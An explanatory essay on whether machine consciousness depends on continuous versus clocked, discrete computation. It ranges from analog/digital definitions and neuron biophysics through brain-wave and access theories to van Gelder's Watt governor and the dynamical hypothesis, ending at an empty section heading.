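# Continuous dynamics and clocked computation: does machine consciousness depend on the difference?

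## What are continuous, discrete, analog, digital and clocked systems?

Brains and digital computers change state in different ways, and philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists disagree about whether the difference matters for consciousness. The voltage across a neuron's membrane is near −70 millivolts at rest. It rises and falls as signals arrive from other cells, passing through every intermediate value. A memory cell in a processor also holds a voltage, but the surrounding circuit treats it as a 0 or a 1 and reads it only at the ticks of a clock. At 3 gigahertz, an ordinary processor speed, the ticks are a third of a nanosecond apart. A description of the machine as a program leaves out what happens between ticks.

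Some theorists think a conscious mind has to change continuously, as a neuron's voltage does. If they are right, no program on an ordinary computer could be conscious, however closely its behaviour matched a person's. Others think the changing voltage is only the means neurons use to process information, and that a machine could do the same processing in steps.

Consciousness in this dispute means phenomenal consciousness, or experience. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, give the taste of chocolate and the feeling of a scraped knee as examples. Computational functionalism is the view that the right computational organisation is enough for consciousness, whatever the material. A functionalist need not think continuity matters. Fitz (2025), in *Testing the Machine Consciousness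 Hypothesis*, plans to look for the beginnings of consciousness in models that live on a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that changes only in steps. But functionalism alone does not settle whether a digital machine can be conscious. As Campero and colleagues point out, a functionalist could hold that the computation behind consciousness is analog and so rule out digital machines, while someone who rejects functionalism could still accept that a digital machine would be conscious if its hardware had the right architecture.

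Much of the argument depends on words that each combine several distinctions. *Memristors for the Curious Outsiders* (2018), an introduction to a kind of electronic component, describes digital computers as working on "discrete representations in discrete steps" and analog computers as working on continuous ones, and adds that the quantities inside an analog computer are proportional to the quantities in the problem. This description combines how time passes in a system, which values its state can take, and how the state represents something else. Whether a clock drives the changes is a separate question.

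### Time and values

A continuous-time system has a state at every instant. A discrete-time system has a state only at successive steps. Bournez and Pouly (2018), in *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation*, fit both into one piece of mathematics. Write φ(t, x) for the state that a system reaches after time t if it starts in state x. Two conditions must hold:

φ(0, x) = x  
φ(t, φ(s, x)) = φ(t + s, x)

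The first line means that the system doesn't change if no time passes. The second means that running the system for a time s and then for a time t gives the same state as running it for s + t. The two kinds of system differ only in which times t the formula allows. If t can only be a whole number, the system's behavior follows from repeatedly applying a single state-transition rule, f(x) = φ(1, x). If t can be any real number and the change is smooth, a differential equation gives the rate of change in each state, which determines the path from a given starting point.

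One simple system written both ways shows the contrast. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, use a quantity that shrinks at a rate proportional to what is left of it:

dx/dt = −λx, with x(0) = 1

An analog computer solves this with an integrator, a circuit whose output voltage is the running total of its input over time. The operator sets the output voltage to its starting value and connects the output back to the input through a multiplier set to λ. This kind of integrator reverses the sign of what it adds up, which provides the minus sign in the equation. When the circuit runs, the voltage falls along the curve that solves the equation, without the circuit following a list of instructions.

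The digital version uses Euler's method, which takes the current rate of change and pretends that it holds for a short time step Δt:

x(n+1) = x(n) − λ·Δt·x(n)

With λ = 1 and Δt = 0.01, every step multiplies x by 0.99. After a hundred steps, or one unit of simulated time, x is about 0.3660, while the exact value is about 0.3679. This half-percent error comes from Euler's approximation and not from stepping itself, since a rule that multiplied x by e^(−0.01) at each step would give the exact value every time, apart from rounding. Neither rule gives values of x between steps.

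Values are a separate question from time. A light switch has two positions, yet a hand can flip it at any instant. Artificial neural networks, as mathematicians define them, have the opposite combination, since each unit's activation can be any real number while the network computes in a sequence of operations. Bournez and Pouly class them as discrete in time and continuous in values, and so does *Analogue Quantum Simulation* (2023), which finds no principled reason why the two should go together. (On a digital chip the real numbers become strings of finitely many digits, so the network as it actually runs is discrete in both respects.)

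### Analog and digital

In *Analog Computation and Representation*, the philosopher Maley (2020) argues that "analog" and "digital" name ways of representing, and that it is a mistake to take them to mean "continuous" and "discrete", as most people would. In *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (2022), he compares two ways for a circuit to hold the number 86. A digital computer uses a row of elements, one for each binary digit, with perhaps five volts for every 1 and zero volts for every 0. An analog computer can use one element at 86 volts. The analog voltage rises and falls with the number, but nothing in the digital row does. For example, going from 127 to 128 flips all eight digits of an eight-digit row, though the number grows by only one.

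Maley defines a representation as analog if the amount of some physical property specifies the quantity it stands for, and if the quantity always increases, or always decreases, as the property increases. Differences in the property smaller than a certain size, which he calls the resolution, do not count. By this definition, a clock hand that ticks is as analog as one that sweeps. If the ticking hand has moved, time has passed, though up to a second can pass without the hand moving, and the tremble of the hand as it lands represents nothing. An hourglass is analog whether it holds liquid or grains of sand.

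His evidence comes from the analog computers of the mid-twentieth century, some of which had parts that jumped. One was a rotating switch that broke contact with one wire before it touched the next, so its output jumped from one voltage to another. Engineers wanted the jump because smooth approximations to it could add small errors that built up into a drift. Anyone who equates analog with continuous has to say that these machines were partly digital, and some philosophers accept that. Maley reports Papayannopoulos's view that wheels which move tooth by tooth are digital. This is partly a quarrel over a word, and engineers do often use "analog" to mean "continuous". But the old machines show that hardware can vary in step with a quantity without varying continuously. So someone who thinks that only an analog system can be conscious has to say which of the two they mean by "analog".

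The choice matters for nerve cells. Maley describes a moth whose auditory neurons fire faster as a hunting bat's cries grow louder. Each spike is all-or-nothing, and neurons in general mix gradual drift with sudden firing. But the firing rate tracks loudness, and Maley counts it as a textbook analog representation.

In 1950, at the seventh Macy conference on cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), the neurophysiologist Ralph Gerard argued that neural computation is more analog than digital. Piccinini, in *Alan Turing and Neural Computation*, finds at least three senses of "analog" and "digital" in the discussion that followed. Speakers used the words to distinguish continuous from discrete variables, to distinguish two kinds of machine (differential analyzers, which solved equations by integrating continuous signals, and digital computers), and to distinguish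 two ways of coding information (by a variable that goes up and down with what it represents, or by numerals). A nervous system can be digital in one sense and analog in another. Walter Pitts told the meeting that the two "are not opposite". According to Kline (2019), in *Inventing an analog past and a digital future in computing*, such concerns had little effect on how people continued to use the terms.

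In *Why the Mind Is in the Head*, McCulloch describes a farmer who tallies a harvest by dropping a pebble in a jug for every sheaf. He calls this digital because a number of things stands for a number. But by Maley's test the jug would be analog, like the sand in the hourglass, because more pebbles mean more sheaves.

### Clocks

In electronics, a clock is a periodic signal that sets when the parts of a digital circuit can change their stored state. Signals take different amounts of time to cross a circuit, so designers use a shared clock to let the slowest ones settle before any part uses the result. Some digital chips, called asynchronous, have no clock. Instead, each part signals the next when its result is ready.

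A system can run in discrete time without a clock. A game of chess advances move by move, and the order of the moves is the same whether the players take an hour or a year. A device can also have a clock without being digital. A sample-and-hold circuit measures a voltage at each tick and holds it until the next, and that voltage can have any value within the circuit's range.

| Example | Time | Values | Representation | Updating |
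|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor | discrete | discrete | digital | global clock |
| Sampled analog signal | discrete | continuous | analog | clocked |
| Ticking second hand | discrete | discrete | analog | regular ticks |
| Cellular automaton | discrete | discrete | none required | all cells together |
| Clockless digital chip | continuous | discrete | digital | asynchronous |
| Electronic analog computer | continuous | continuous | analog | no clock |

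The entries depend on the level of description, meaning the level of detail at which one describes a system. The processor in the top row is discrete when described as a machine that handles bits. Described in volts, it has a state at every instant, and a memory cell that goes from 0 to 1 passes through the values in between. Maley, in *Clarifying the Continuous and the Discrete*, concludes more generally that calling something continuous or discrete is relative. Bournez and Pouly also allow some flexibility in their classification. They put the standard cellular automaton under discrete time but allow that one whose cells update asynchronously could count as a continuous-time system.

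### Two questions about consciousness

Objections to digital consciousness differ in what they target and in how much they would prove if they were right. Campero and colleagues sort fourteen of them on both counts. For the target they borrow three levels from the vision scientist David Marr:

- Level 1 is the mapping from inputs to outputs.
- Level 2 is the procedure that produces the mapping. Two sorting programs can put the same list in the same order by different steps, and they then differ at this level only.
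- Level 3 is the physical structure that carries out the procedure.

The paper grades the force of an objection in three degrees. A degree 1 objection counts against computational functionalism but leaves digital consciousness possible. If a degree 2 objection is right, building the right structure in a digital machine would be very difficult in practice, and if a degree 3 objection is right, it would be impossible. The paper takes no side, and its authors disagree about how good the arguments are.

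Two of the fourteen objections bear directly on the contrast between the neuron and the memory cell. One, headed "physical time", is classed as level 2, degree 1. Theorists of computation define an algorithm by its steps and their order, and leave out how long a step takes. If experience depends on pace, going through the right steps is not enough to produce it. This objection would not rule out consciousness in digital machines, since engineers can build them to run at a required speed. Campero and colleagues think it shows the need for a richer notion of computation more than it refutes the spirit of functionalism.

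"Analog processing" is also at level 2, but at degree 3. On this view, the computations behind consciousness are essentially analog, so a digital machine could approximate them but never carry them out. Campero and colleagues say the key issue is whether consciousness needs analog processing itself, or only a function that the brain implements with analog methods and a digital machine could also implement. Even if consciousness does need analog processing, that would not rule out conscious machines with analog parts.

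How much this objection excludes depends on what "analog" means in it. If consciousness needs quantities that represent by their size, then a device that moves in discrete steps could qualify, and continuity doesn't matter. If it needs only continuous time, a clockless digital chip might already qualify. The objection clearly separates neurons from every machine that handles bits only if it requires continuous values, with or without continuous time, and only if the description in bits is the relevant one.

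The argument from continuity to the impossibility of digital consciousness depends on two independent claims, that experience requires continuous change and that digital machines lack it. Someone can accept the first claim and reply that transistors change continuously too. A defender of the argument then has to explain why continuous change in the voltages isn't enough and the computational states must also change continuously. Someone else can accept that a computer moves in steps at every level that matters and still ask why experience should require continuous change.

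## Does the brain run continuously, in discrete events, or both?

Arguments that experience needs continuous change usually start from the brain, since brains are the only systems that nearly everyone agrees can be conscious. So it matters how continuous brain activity is.

### From input to spike

A neuron receives signals at synapses, the junctions where other cells release chemicals called neurotransmitters onto it. The neurotransmitter opens channels in the neuron's membrane, charged atoms flow through, and the voltage across the membrane shifts, usually by less than a millivolt. The shift fades over ten or twenty milliseconds. It is graded, meaning its size varies with how many channels open and how far the signal spreads to reach the cell body.

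Thousands of these shifts overlap, some pushing the voltage up and others pushing it down. A standard simplified model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, describes the running total with one equation:

C dV/dt = −g(V − E) + I(t)

V is the membrane voltage, E is its resting level of about −70 millivolts, and I(t) is the current arriving from the synapses. The g term is a leak that pulls the voltage back toward rest, and C sets how much current it takes to change the voltage. So far, the neuron is continuous in both time and values.

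At around −55 millivolts, sodium channels open in large numbers. Sodium ions rush in and raise the voltage further, which opens still more channels. The voltage rises to about +30 millivolts and falls back, all within a millisecond or two. This is a spike, or action potential. It travels along the axon, the cell's output fibre, and each stretch of axon regenerates it at full size. A stronger input therefore makes the neuron fire sooner or more often, but doesn't make the spike bigger. The simple model represents spikes with an extra rule that records a spike when V reaches the threshold and sets V back to rest. This makes the model a hybrid, in which V changes smoothly between spikes and jumps at each one.

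The jump is a feature of the model. Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 equations, which describe the ion channels, produce the spike as a steep but smooth curve. They also allow partial spikes, but over a range of inputs so narrow that a real, noisy cell nearly always fires fully or not at all. At a smaller scale, events are discrete again. A single ion channel switches between open and shut, and the sending cell releases neurotransmitter in packets. The membrane voltage looks smooth because so many channels contribute to it.

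A neuron's spikes are all-or-none in size but continuous in their timing. No clock signal restricts when neurons can fire. A spike can start at any instant, except in the millisecond or so after the previous one, and it reaches the next cell after a delay that depends on the axon's length and thickness.

Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, repeatedly injected the same current into neurons in slices of rat cortex. When the current was constant, the spike times varied from one run to the next. When it fluctuated as real synaptic input does, the spikes recurred at the same times to within a millisecond. The machinery that generates spikes is therefore fairly reliable, and much of the noise comes from elsewhere. Allen and Stevens (1994), in *An Evaluation of Causes for Unreliability of Synaptic Transmission*, found that more than half of the spikes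 arriving at individual synapses in the hippocampus produced no response in the receiving cell. Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, simulated very thin axons and found that the random opening and closing of ion channels shifted the arrival of spikes by something on the order of milliseconds over a few millimetres. Circuits that pool many cells can be much more precise, and people can locate a sound from a difference of about ten microseconds between its arrival at each ear. Still, noise limits how precisely any cell can use a continuous quantity.

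Some neurons, such as the light-sensitive cells of the retina, signal with graded voltages and hardly depend on spikes. Even in cells that do spike, graded voltages can reach the far end of the axon. Alle and Geiger (2006), in *Combined Analog and Action Potential Coding in Hippocampal Mossy Fibers*, found that voltage changes too small to trigger a spike traveled along the axon and altered how much neurotransmitter the next spike released. The signal to the receiving cell therefore depends on both a discrete event and a continuous quantity.

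### Is neural computation digital, analog or neither?

In the early years of computing, the all-or-none spike, which resembles a binary digit, convinced McCulloch, Pitts and von Neumann that neurons were binary logical devices, as Monaco and Hwang (2022) recount in *Neurodynamical Computing at the Information Boundaries of Intelligent Systems*. The neurophysiologist Walter Freeman later called this view a "basic misunderstanding of brain function".

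Piccinini and Bahar (2013), in *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition*, argue that neurons compute, but that their computation is neither digital nor analog. Against the digital view, they note that a digital computer works on strings of digits, which come in finitely many kinds that the machine can reliably tell apart, and that each digit has a definite place in its string. If a spike is a 1 and the absence of a spike is a 0, one has to say how long an absence lasts, because a silent tenth of a second could be one 0 or a hundred. McCulloch and Pitts avoided this problem by assuming that all their model neurons updated together at fixed intervals. Piccinini and Bahar see no evidence for such intervals in real nervous systems, and no principled way to say which spikes belong to the same string or in what order to read spikes from different cells.

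Piccinini and Bahar also argue against the analog view. They take analog computation to work on continuous signals, whereas a train of spikes consists of separate all-or-none events. The effect downstream depends mostly on how many spikes arrive and when, not on the exact course of the voltage during each one. The firing rate varies by degrees, so the signal is graded in a way that digits aren't, but it is built from discrete parts. They conclude that neural computation is its own kind of computation and needs its own mathematics.

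I(t) and V in the equation above are continuous, so a critic could say that Piccinini and Bahar give too much weight to communication between cells and too little to what happens inside them. They would answer that they are describing typical neural signals, and most long-distance signalling in the brain uses spikes. The other obvious disagreement is partly about words, since Maley's definition of "analog" doesn't require continuity and so lets him count a firing rate as analog.

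Piccinini and Bahar's conclusion undermines both the argument that computers can't be conscious because they are digital and brains are analog, and the reply that spikes make the brain digital. They think neural computation depends on features such as the rate and timing of spikes, which a physical medium other than neurons could also have. A functionalist can therefore accept their account and look for consciousness in an artificial system that computes in the same way.

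The brain may also be discrete on timescales longer than that of spikes. Monaco and Hwang point to evidence from mice and humans that cognition moves through distinct states, including units of movement that last about a third of a second. They also note a difficulty for purely continuous accounts of the mind, since an instruction such as "if x is above zero, do this, otherwise do that" needs an abrupt change of state somewhere.

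### Biological computationalism

Piccinini and Bahar leave open which physical medium carries out the computation. Milinkovic and Aru (2025), in *On biological and artificial consciousness*, argue that an account of consciousness can't leave this open. Their position, biological computationalism, falls between computational functionalism and the view that consciousness depends on the particular processes of living things. They accept that the brain computes, but think its way of computing can't be separated from its physical makeup.

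The first of their three reasons is that biological computation is hybrid. Spikes and neurotransmitter release are events, but they take place within continuously changing voltages and chemical concentrations. These continuous quantities determine when an event happens, and the event then changes them.

Second, Milinkovic and Aru think that the brain's scales can't be separated as a computer's can. An engineer can describe a computer's program without describing its transistors, and the same program can run on different chips. In the brain, they think, ion channels, cells, circuits and the whole brain all affect one another, so a change to the "hardware" would also change the computation.

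The third reason is metabolic. The brain has a limited energy supply (it uses about a fifth of the energy the body consumes at rest), and in their view this limit shapes what the brain can represent and how it learns. The same limit also makes its scales inseparable, since a system that uses its own physics to compute doesn't have to spend energy keeping the levels apart.

Milinkovic and Aru conclude that current AI systems are unlikely to reproduce conscious processing as it occurs in biology, but not that only living things can be conscious. *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2025), the press summary, suggests looking for "the right kind of computing matter" instead of the right program. This would be a physical system whose algorithm is inseparable from its own dynamics. Brain-like chips might be a step in that direction, though a chip that copies only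 the spikes would lack most of what the theory requires.

The claim about scales is the most open to objection, because brains can also be described as having separable software and hardware. *How Good Are Neuron Models?* (Gerstner and Naud, 2009) discusses simple threshold models that predict a cortical neuron's spike times well without following individual ion channels. Monaco and Hwang, who are critical of comparing brains to computers, still expect to find what they call a base layer, a middle level of organisation that carries the computation and is insulated from the details beneath it, as transistor states are in a chip. The axon already does something similar by restoring every spike to full size, which removes small disturbances. Digital circuits restore their 0s and 1s for the same purpose.

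Milinkovic and Aru could reply that a description can be useful without marking a real boundary. A model that ignores ion channels works until something, such as a drug, affects the channels. The small voltages that Alle and Geiger found at the ends of axons are a good example of detail that a description based only on spikes leaves out. But heat or a faulty power supply also changes what a processor computes, and nobody concludes that the processor has no software. Separability looks like a matter of degree. The brain probably has less of it than a computer does, and it's unclear how much less would matter.

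Even complete inseparability would need a further argument to connect it with experience. A heart muscle cell also combines smooth voltages with sudden spikes, has processes that interact across scales, and runs on limited energy. The cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, has all three features, yet people born without one are conscious. So the features aren't sufficient. They might still be necessary, but every known conscious creature has them along with many other features, so it is hard to tell which ones matter.

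### Waves that add

Milinkovic and Aru give equal weight to continuous and discrete processes. Earl Miller, Scott Brincat and Jefferson Roy, neuroscientists at MIT, give much more weight to the continuous ones in *Analog Cognition and Consciousness*, a review published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in August 2026. They argue that thought and consciousness arise from analog computations carried out by brain waves, the rhythmic rise and fall of electrical activity across large groups of neurons.

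The basic operation is interference. Where two waves meet, their heights add. If each has a height of 1, two crests give 2, a crest and a trough give 0, and two troughs give −2. A crest that meets a wave a quarter of a cycle behind it gives 1. Two waves can represent any value between these extremes, depending on their phase (how far each is through its cycle), according to an account of a lecture by Miller from the Picower Institute, where the three work. Many such sums can take place at once in different parts of the cortex, whereas a digital circuit performs its operations in sequence.

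In the theory, slower waves in the alpha and beta bands carry goals and rules, and they control where and when faster gamma waves can process information from the senses. The waves arise from the spiking of neurons and also influence it through ephaptic coupling, the direct effect of an electric field on nearby cells. The paper proposes that consciousness emerges when the wave patterns bring the cortex into "an organized, globally integrated state".

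Wave interference by itself only adds and subtracts. To do anything that depends on whether a sum is large enough, the brain has to turn the sum into a choice, and the neuron's threshold is the obvious place for that. So even if Miller and his colleagues are right about the waves, the whole system is probably a hybrid of continuous and discrete processes. There is also little evidence so far that the waves compute. According to the Picower Institute, Miller acknowledges that the next step is to look for direct evidence of the analog computations.

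The main support for the link with consciousness comes from general anaesthesia. Miller's group and the anaesthetist Emery Brown found that three drugs with different molecular mechanisms disrupt wave dynamics in similar ways, altering the balance of power between slow and fast waves and interfering with the waves that link sensory areas to higher ones. Closer To Truth's *Miller's Brain Waves' Analog Organization of Cortex* describes a 2025 study of two drugs, ketamine and dexmedetomidine. Under both, matching regions of the two hemispheres became more closely in phase, the reverse of the pattern in an animal awake and working on a task. If different drugs all remove consciousness and disturb the waves in similar ways, the waves are a reasonable place to look for what consciousness depends on.

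These results show that wave organisation and consciousness change together, but not that one produces the other. Anaesthetics act on receptors and channels, so they also change how neurons fire, and the disturbed waves could be a side effect of that. The size of a wave can't be what matters. Miller has said that consciousness comes when wave patterns are large enough to unify the cortex, but *Complexity of cortical wave patterns of the wake mouse cortex* reports that cortex-wide travelling waves dominated in anaesthetised mice, and that waking brought more complex, local patterns. Miller can reply that a pattern can be widespread without being organised, which fits the findings on phase. *Oscillatory dynamics as the coordination layer of the organism* gives a similar reply to the objection that brain rhythms persist under anaesthesia while thinking stops, which is that the coordination between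 the rhythms changes. Under propofol, for example, the fast rhythm is strongest at the peak of the slow one, whereas it is normally strongest at the trough.

That reply helps the theory that consciousness depends on waves, but it gives little support to the claim that the waves must be analog. Order, phase and the coupling between rhythms describe how the waves are organised. The anaesthesia findings would look the same if consciousness depended on that organisation rather than on continuous values.

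### From continuous to discrete

Yang (2026), in *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation*, gives continuity almost the opposite role. The paper concerns conscious access, meaning that a person can report and reason about some content, and sets phenomenal experience aside. Yang divides the brain's work between two systems. System C ("continuous") handles perception and movement using quantities that vary smoothly. System D ("discrete") handles symbols, such as a category DOG that stays the same whether the dog is near or far, and whether the person sees it or hears its name.

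Access requires a translation from the first system to the second:

T: N(x) → s

Here x is a state of System C, N(x) is the neighbourhood of similar states around it, and s is a single symbol. All the slightly different ways a dog can look map to one symbol, which does not preserve the differences. A return path leads from the symbol to a neighbourhood of continuous states, though not necessarily the original one. Yang uses this path to explain what happens when someone imagines a dog.

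Some evidence for System D comes from single neurons in the human temporal lobe. One responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston and to her name, written or spoken, but not to other people. Yang also cites arithmetic mistakes. Someone who estimates 3.2 + 4.9 by a rough sense of size will give answers scattered around 8.1, while someone who calculates and forgets to carry will say 7.1. Yang's claim that no one ever answers 11.4 is surely too strong, but the two patterns of error suggest two ways of representing numbers.

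Yang treats spikes as "biophysical implementation details", arguing that the information in System C lies in averages over many cells and over time, which vary smoothly. Piccinini and Bahar, who deny that neural signals are continuous because spikes are discrete, would object. The same tissue can count as discrete or continuous, depending on whether we look at spikes or averages. Continuous change can also produce discrete states. Yang suggests that a network of cells settles into one of several stable patterns, as a ball rolls into one of several hollows.

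If the theory is right, activity should become simpler and more categorical as it passes from sensory areas to the areas that handle symbols. This change should be clearer when a person reports a stimulus than when they miss it, and it should come slightly later than the sensory activity. Researchers could check these predictions with existing recording methods.

Yang and Miller don't directly contradict each other, because Miller's anaesthesia evidence is about whether someone is conscious at all, while Yang asks which contents a conscious person can report. But for Yang, content that stays in continuous form remains subconscious, so continuity can't be what makes it accessible. Someone who thinks we experience more than we can report could still say that experience belongs to System C and that only the report needs symbols. Yang's predictions are about access, so they wouldn't settle whether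 that view is right.

The brain's voltages, electric fields and spike timing vary continuously. Nobody has tested whether consciousness needs this continuity. A test would have to remove it while keeping the rest of the brain's organisation intact. Anaesthetics do nearly the reverse, disrupting that organisation while voltages keep changing as continuously as in a waking brain.

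## Why do some theorists deny that a step-by-step program can be a mind?

Philosophers have also asked whether continuity matters for cognition, meaning abilities such as perceiving, deciding and controlling movement. A theory of cognition need not explain experience. In the 1990s the dominant theory was that a mind is a kind of digital computer that follows rules to turn one arrangement of symbols into the next. The philosopher Tim van Gelder thought that the governor, a part of eighteenth-century steam engines, was a better model.

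### Two ways to steady an engine

A steam engine that drives machinery has to turn at a steady speed, though its load and steam pressure keep changing. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), van Gelder compares two devices that could keep it steady by opening and closing the steam valve. One is an imaginary computational governor, which repeats a short program:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel, the heavy wheel that the engine turns.
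2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they match, return to step 1. If they don't, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it should change, and calculate how far to move the valve.
4. Move the valve and return to step 1.

Each job has its own component, and the components pass one another numbers that stand for speeds and pressures. Van Gelder thinks these features (separate components, representations, computation and working in sequence) usually occur together.

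The other device is real. James Watt borrowed it from windmills. A vertical spindle turns with the flywheel and carries two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and the arms rise, and a linkage partly closes the valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. Van Gelder describes the arms with one equation:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

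θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, so the left side is the acceleration of the arms. On the right, the first term is the outward push from the rotation. ω is the engine's speed and n is the gear ratio, which makes nω the speed of the spindle. The sine appears because a ball farther from the spindle gets a stronger push, and the cosine because only part of that push acts in the direction the ball can move. The second term is gravity pulling the arms down, with g for its strength and l for the length of the arms. The last term is friction at the hinges, which grows with the arms' speed and lets them settle.

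If the engine's speed stayed constant, the arms would settle where the first two terms cancel, at cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). For arms half a metre long, that is about 60 degrees when the spindle turns 60 times a minute and about 66 degrees when it turns 66 times. But the rising arms close the valve and slow the engine, so a second equation, for the engine's speed, has to include θ. Neither equation can be solved without the other, which is why van Gelder calls arm angle and engine speed coupled. The engine's speed affects how the arms' motion is changing, and the arm angle affects how the engine's speed is changing, so the speed at a given moment doesn't determine the angle at that moment.

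### Does the arm angle represent the speed?

Van Gelder denies that the governor works by having the arm angle represent the engine's speed to the valve. By his definition, a representation is a state that stands in for something else and so lets a system behave appropriately toward it. He points out that engineers explain the governor without mentioning representations, and that a correlation between two things doesn't make one represent the other. He also thinks the two are hardly correlated, since the arms lag behind the engine except when both have settled. His main reason is that arm angle and engine speed are coupled. Because they are "both determined by, and determining, each other's behavior", he thinks representation is too simple a concept for their relationship.

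Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), replies that the arm angle is a representation because of how the valve uses it. A flywheel's speed can't move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form that could, and someone who didn't understand the governor would need to learn this. He says the lag doesn't matter, because representations can be late or wrong. He borrows the philosopher Ruth Millikan's example of a radiation detector that only ever gives false alarms. Its alarms still represent radiation leaks, because that is their function. As for the coupling, he sees no reason why a thing can't stand in for something it also affects.

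The computational governor supports Bechtel on this last point. Its stored measurement depends on the engine's speed and affects that speed through the valve, yet van Gelder counts the measurement as a representation. He could reply that the influence alternates in the computational governor, whereas it goes both ways at once in Watt's, but it isn't clear why that should matter to whether something represents.

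*What else could it be?* (2010), a post on a psychology blog sympathetic to van Gelder, used the governor to introduce an alternative to mental representation. *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), on the same blog, conceded that Bechtel might be right on one point. But the significance of that point would be limited, because Bechtel admits that his notion makes representations common, and he finds them even in the chemistry of fermentation. Van Gelder could accept representations of this kind and still deny that the governor is a digital computer.

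In *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, Isaac thinks opponents of computational theories have relied too much on intuitions about simple devices like Watt's governor. He suggests they consider the MONIAC instead, a machine that modelled a national economy with water flowing between tanks. Its water levels changed continuously and affected one another, as the governor's arms and the engine do, yet they represented quantities of money. Continuous, coupled change is therefore compatible with both representation and computation.

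### The dynamical hypothesis

In 1998 van Gelder generalised his view into the dynamical hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, whenever a person or animal does something cognitive, the behaviour comes from a dynamical system at the highest level of organisation relevant to explaining it, and cognitive scientists should use the mathematics of dynamical systems to understand that behaviour. Because the hypothesis is about the highest relevant level, continuous voltages in neurons would not be enough to confirm it. At that level, the quantities that explain a decision might be strengths of preference.

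Van Gelder calls a system dynamical if it is quantitative, meaning that distances between its states, or between moments in time, systematically affect what it does. Arms at 61 degrees behave almost like arms at 60. In a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, two symbols are usually just different, not nearer or farther apart. The numbers on the machine's steps only mark their order, and van Gelder remarks that names from the New York telephone directory would do as well.

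Van Gelder argues that a program fixes the order of its steps, while a dynamical model also fixes how long each change takes. If the computational governor ran on a machine that needed a minute for each cycle, it would still be following its program correctly while the engine raced out of control. Watt's governor has no such slow version, because arms that responded more slowly would obey a different equation. Van Gelder thinks minds resemble Watt's governor in this respect, since people and animals have to act while the world around them changes.

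One of his examples is decision field theory, a model by the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and Jim Townsend. In this model, a person's preference for each option rises and falls as their attention moves among the possible gains and losses, and they choose when one preference reaches a threshold. The model therefore predicts both what the person chooses and how long the choice takes.

Defenders of computational theories can reply that they consider time too. Computer scientists count the steps a program needs, and psychologists compare such counts with people's reaction times. Engineers build digital controllers that must finish each cycle by a deadline, and digital governors now control many engines. But in all these cases the timing comes from the hardware or from an added assumption about how long a step takes, so van Gelder is right that the program alone doesn't supply it. This is Campero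 and colleagues' "physical time" objection applied to cognition, and it doesn't rule out digital machines here either.

Van Gelder restricts the dynamical hypothesis to natural agents and says it need not take a position on artificial ones, so it gives only limited support to the claim that a step-by-step program can't be a mind.

### Does continuity do the explaining?

In mathematics, a rule that takes each state to the next is also a dynamical system, and Bournez and Pouly's formula covers both such rules and differential equations. Van Gelder answers that he means only quantitative systems, but these can also move in steps. He describes decision field theory itself with difference equations, which give the change in preference from a time t to a later time t + h. Unlike a program's steps, each of these has a duration.

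Even ordinary computers may pass van Gelder's test when they run certain programs. In an artificial neural network, similar inputs usually produce similar outputs, so distances between states matter. Van Gelder says that a computer running a dynamical model is only a tool for working out what the model does, and isn't itself a dynamical system of the relevant kind. Yet he also says that a lower-level system implements a higher-level one when the higher-level variables are built out of the lower-level ones. A neural network's activations are built out of bits in this way, so a network running on a computer seems to count as a quantitative system that the digital one implements.

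Another of van Gelder's examples shows how little an explanation by differential equations may depend on continuity. Scott Kelso asked people to wag both index fingers at the same rate. At low speeds they could keep the fingers in phase or in antiphase, with one finger half a cycle behind the other. As they sped up, the antiphase pattern broke down and only the in-phase pattern remained. A simple model of this, which Kelso developed with Hermann Haken and Herbert Bunz, has one variable, φ, for how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle:

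dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Both patterns, φ = 0 and φ = π, make the right side of the equation zero, so φ stays at either value if nothing disturbs it. A small disturbance near π changes at a rate of a − 4b times its size, so it dies away while b/a is above one quarter. As the fingers speed up, b/a falls. Once it is below one quarter, a disturbance grows and the fingers slip into phase.

Now replace the equation with a rule that moves in steps of length Δt:

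φ(n+1) = φ(n) − Δt(a sin φ(n) + 2b sin 2φ(n))

Near π, each step multiplies a small disturbance by 1 + Δt(a − 4b). With a = 1 and Δt = 0.01, the multiplier is 0.998 when b = 0.3, so the disturbance shrinks, and 1.002 when b = 0.2, so it grows. As long as the steps are short, the antiphase pattern breaks down at b/a = 1/4, exactly as it does in the continuous model. In both cases, the explanation is that the pattern loses its stability.

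One example can't show that continuity never matters, and some systems are much more sensitive to the size of the steps. But anyone who thinks continuity is essential to cognition has to find a case in which the explanation fails without it. Mitchell made a related point about the dynamical hypothesis in *Theories of structure versus theories of change* (1998). She thinks explaining cognition requires both computational and dynamical ideas, and that how information-processing structures emerge in complex dynamical systems matters more than making computation analog. In *Is the Brain Analog or Digital?* (2000), Eliasmith likewise says that the continuity of a neuron's membrane voltage may be uninteresting if it doesn't affect cognitive behaviour. He also argues that, because of noise, the brain is discrete at the level that explains cognition.

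According to Zednik (2011), philosophers generally understand computational models as descriptions of mechanisms and dynamical models as statements of laws. Bechtel thinks some dynamical models are statements of laws, including decision field theory, whose variables represent features of the behaviour rather than interacting parts. He thinks such models complement the search for mechanisms. The finger equation, for instance, describes a pattern that any adequate mechanism has to produce, but we can't infer from it whether that mechanism works continuously.

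### Are dynamics and computation the same thing?

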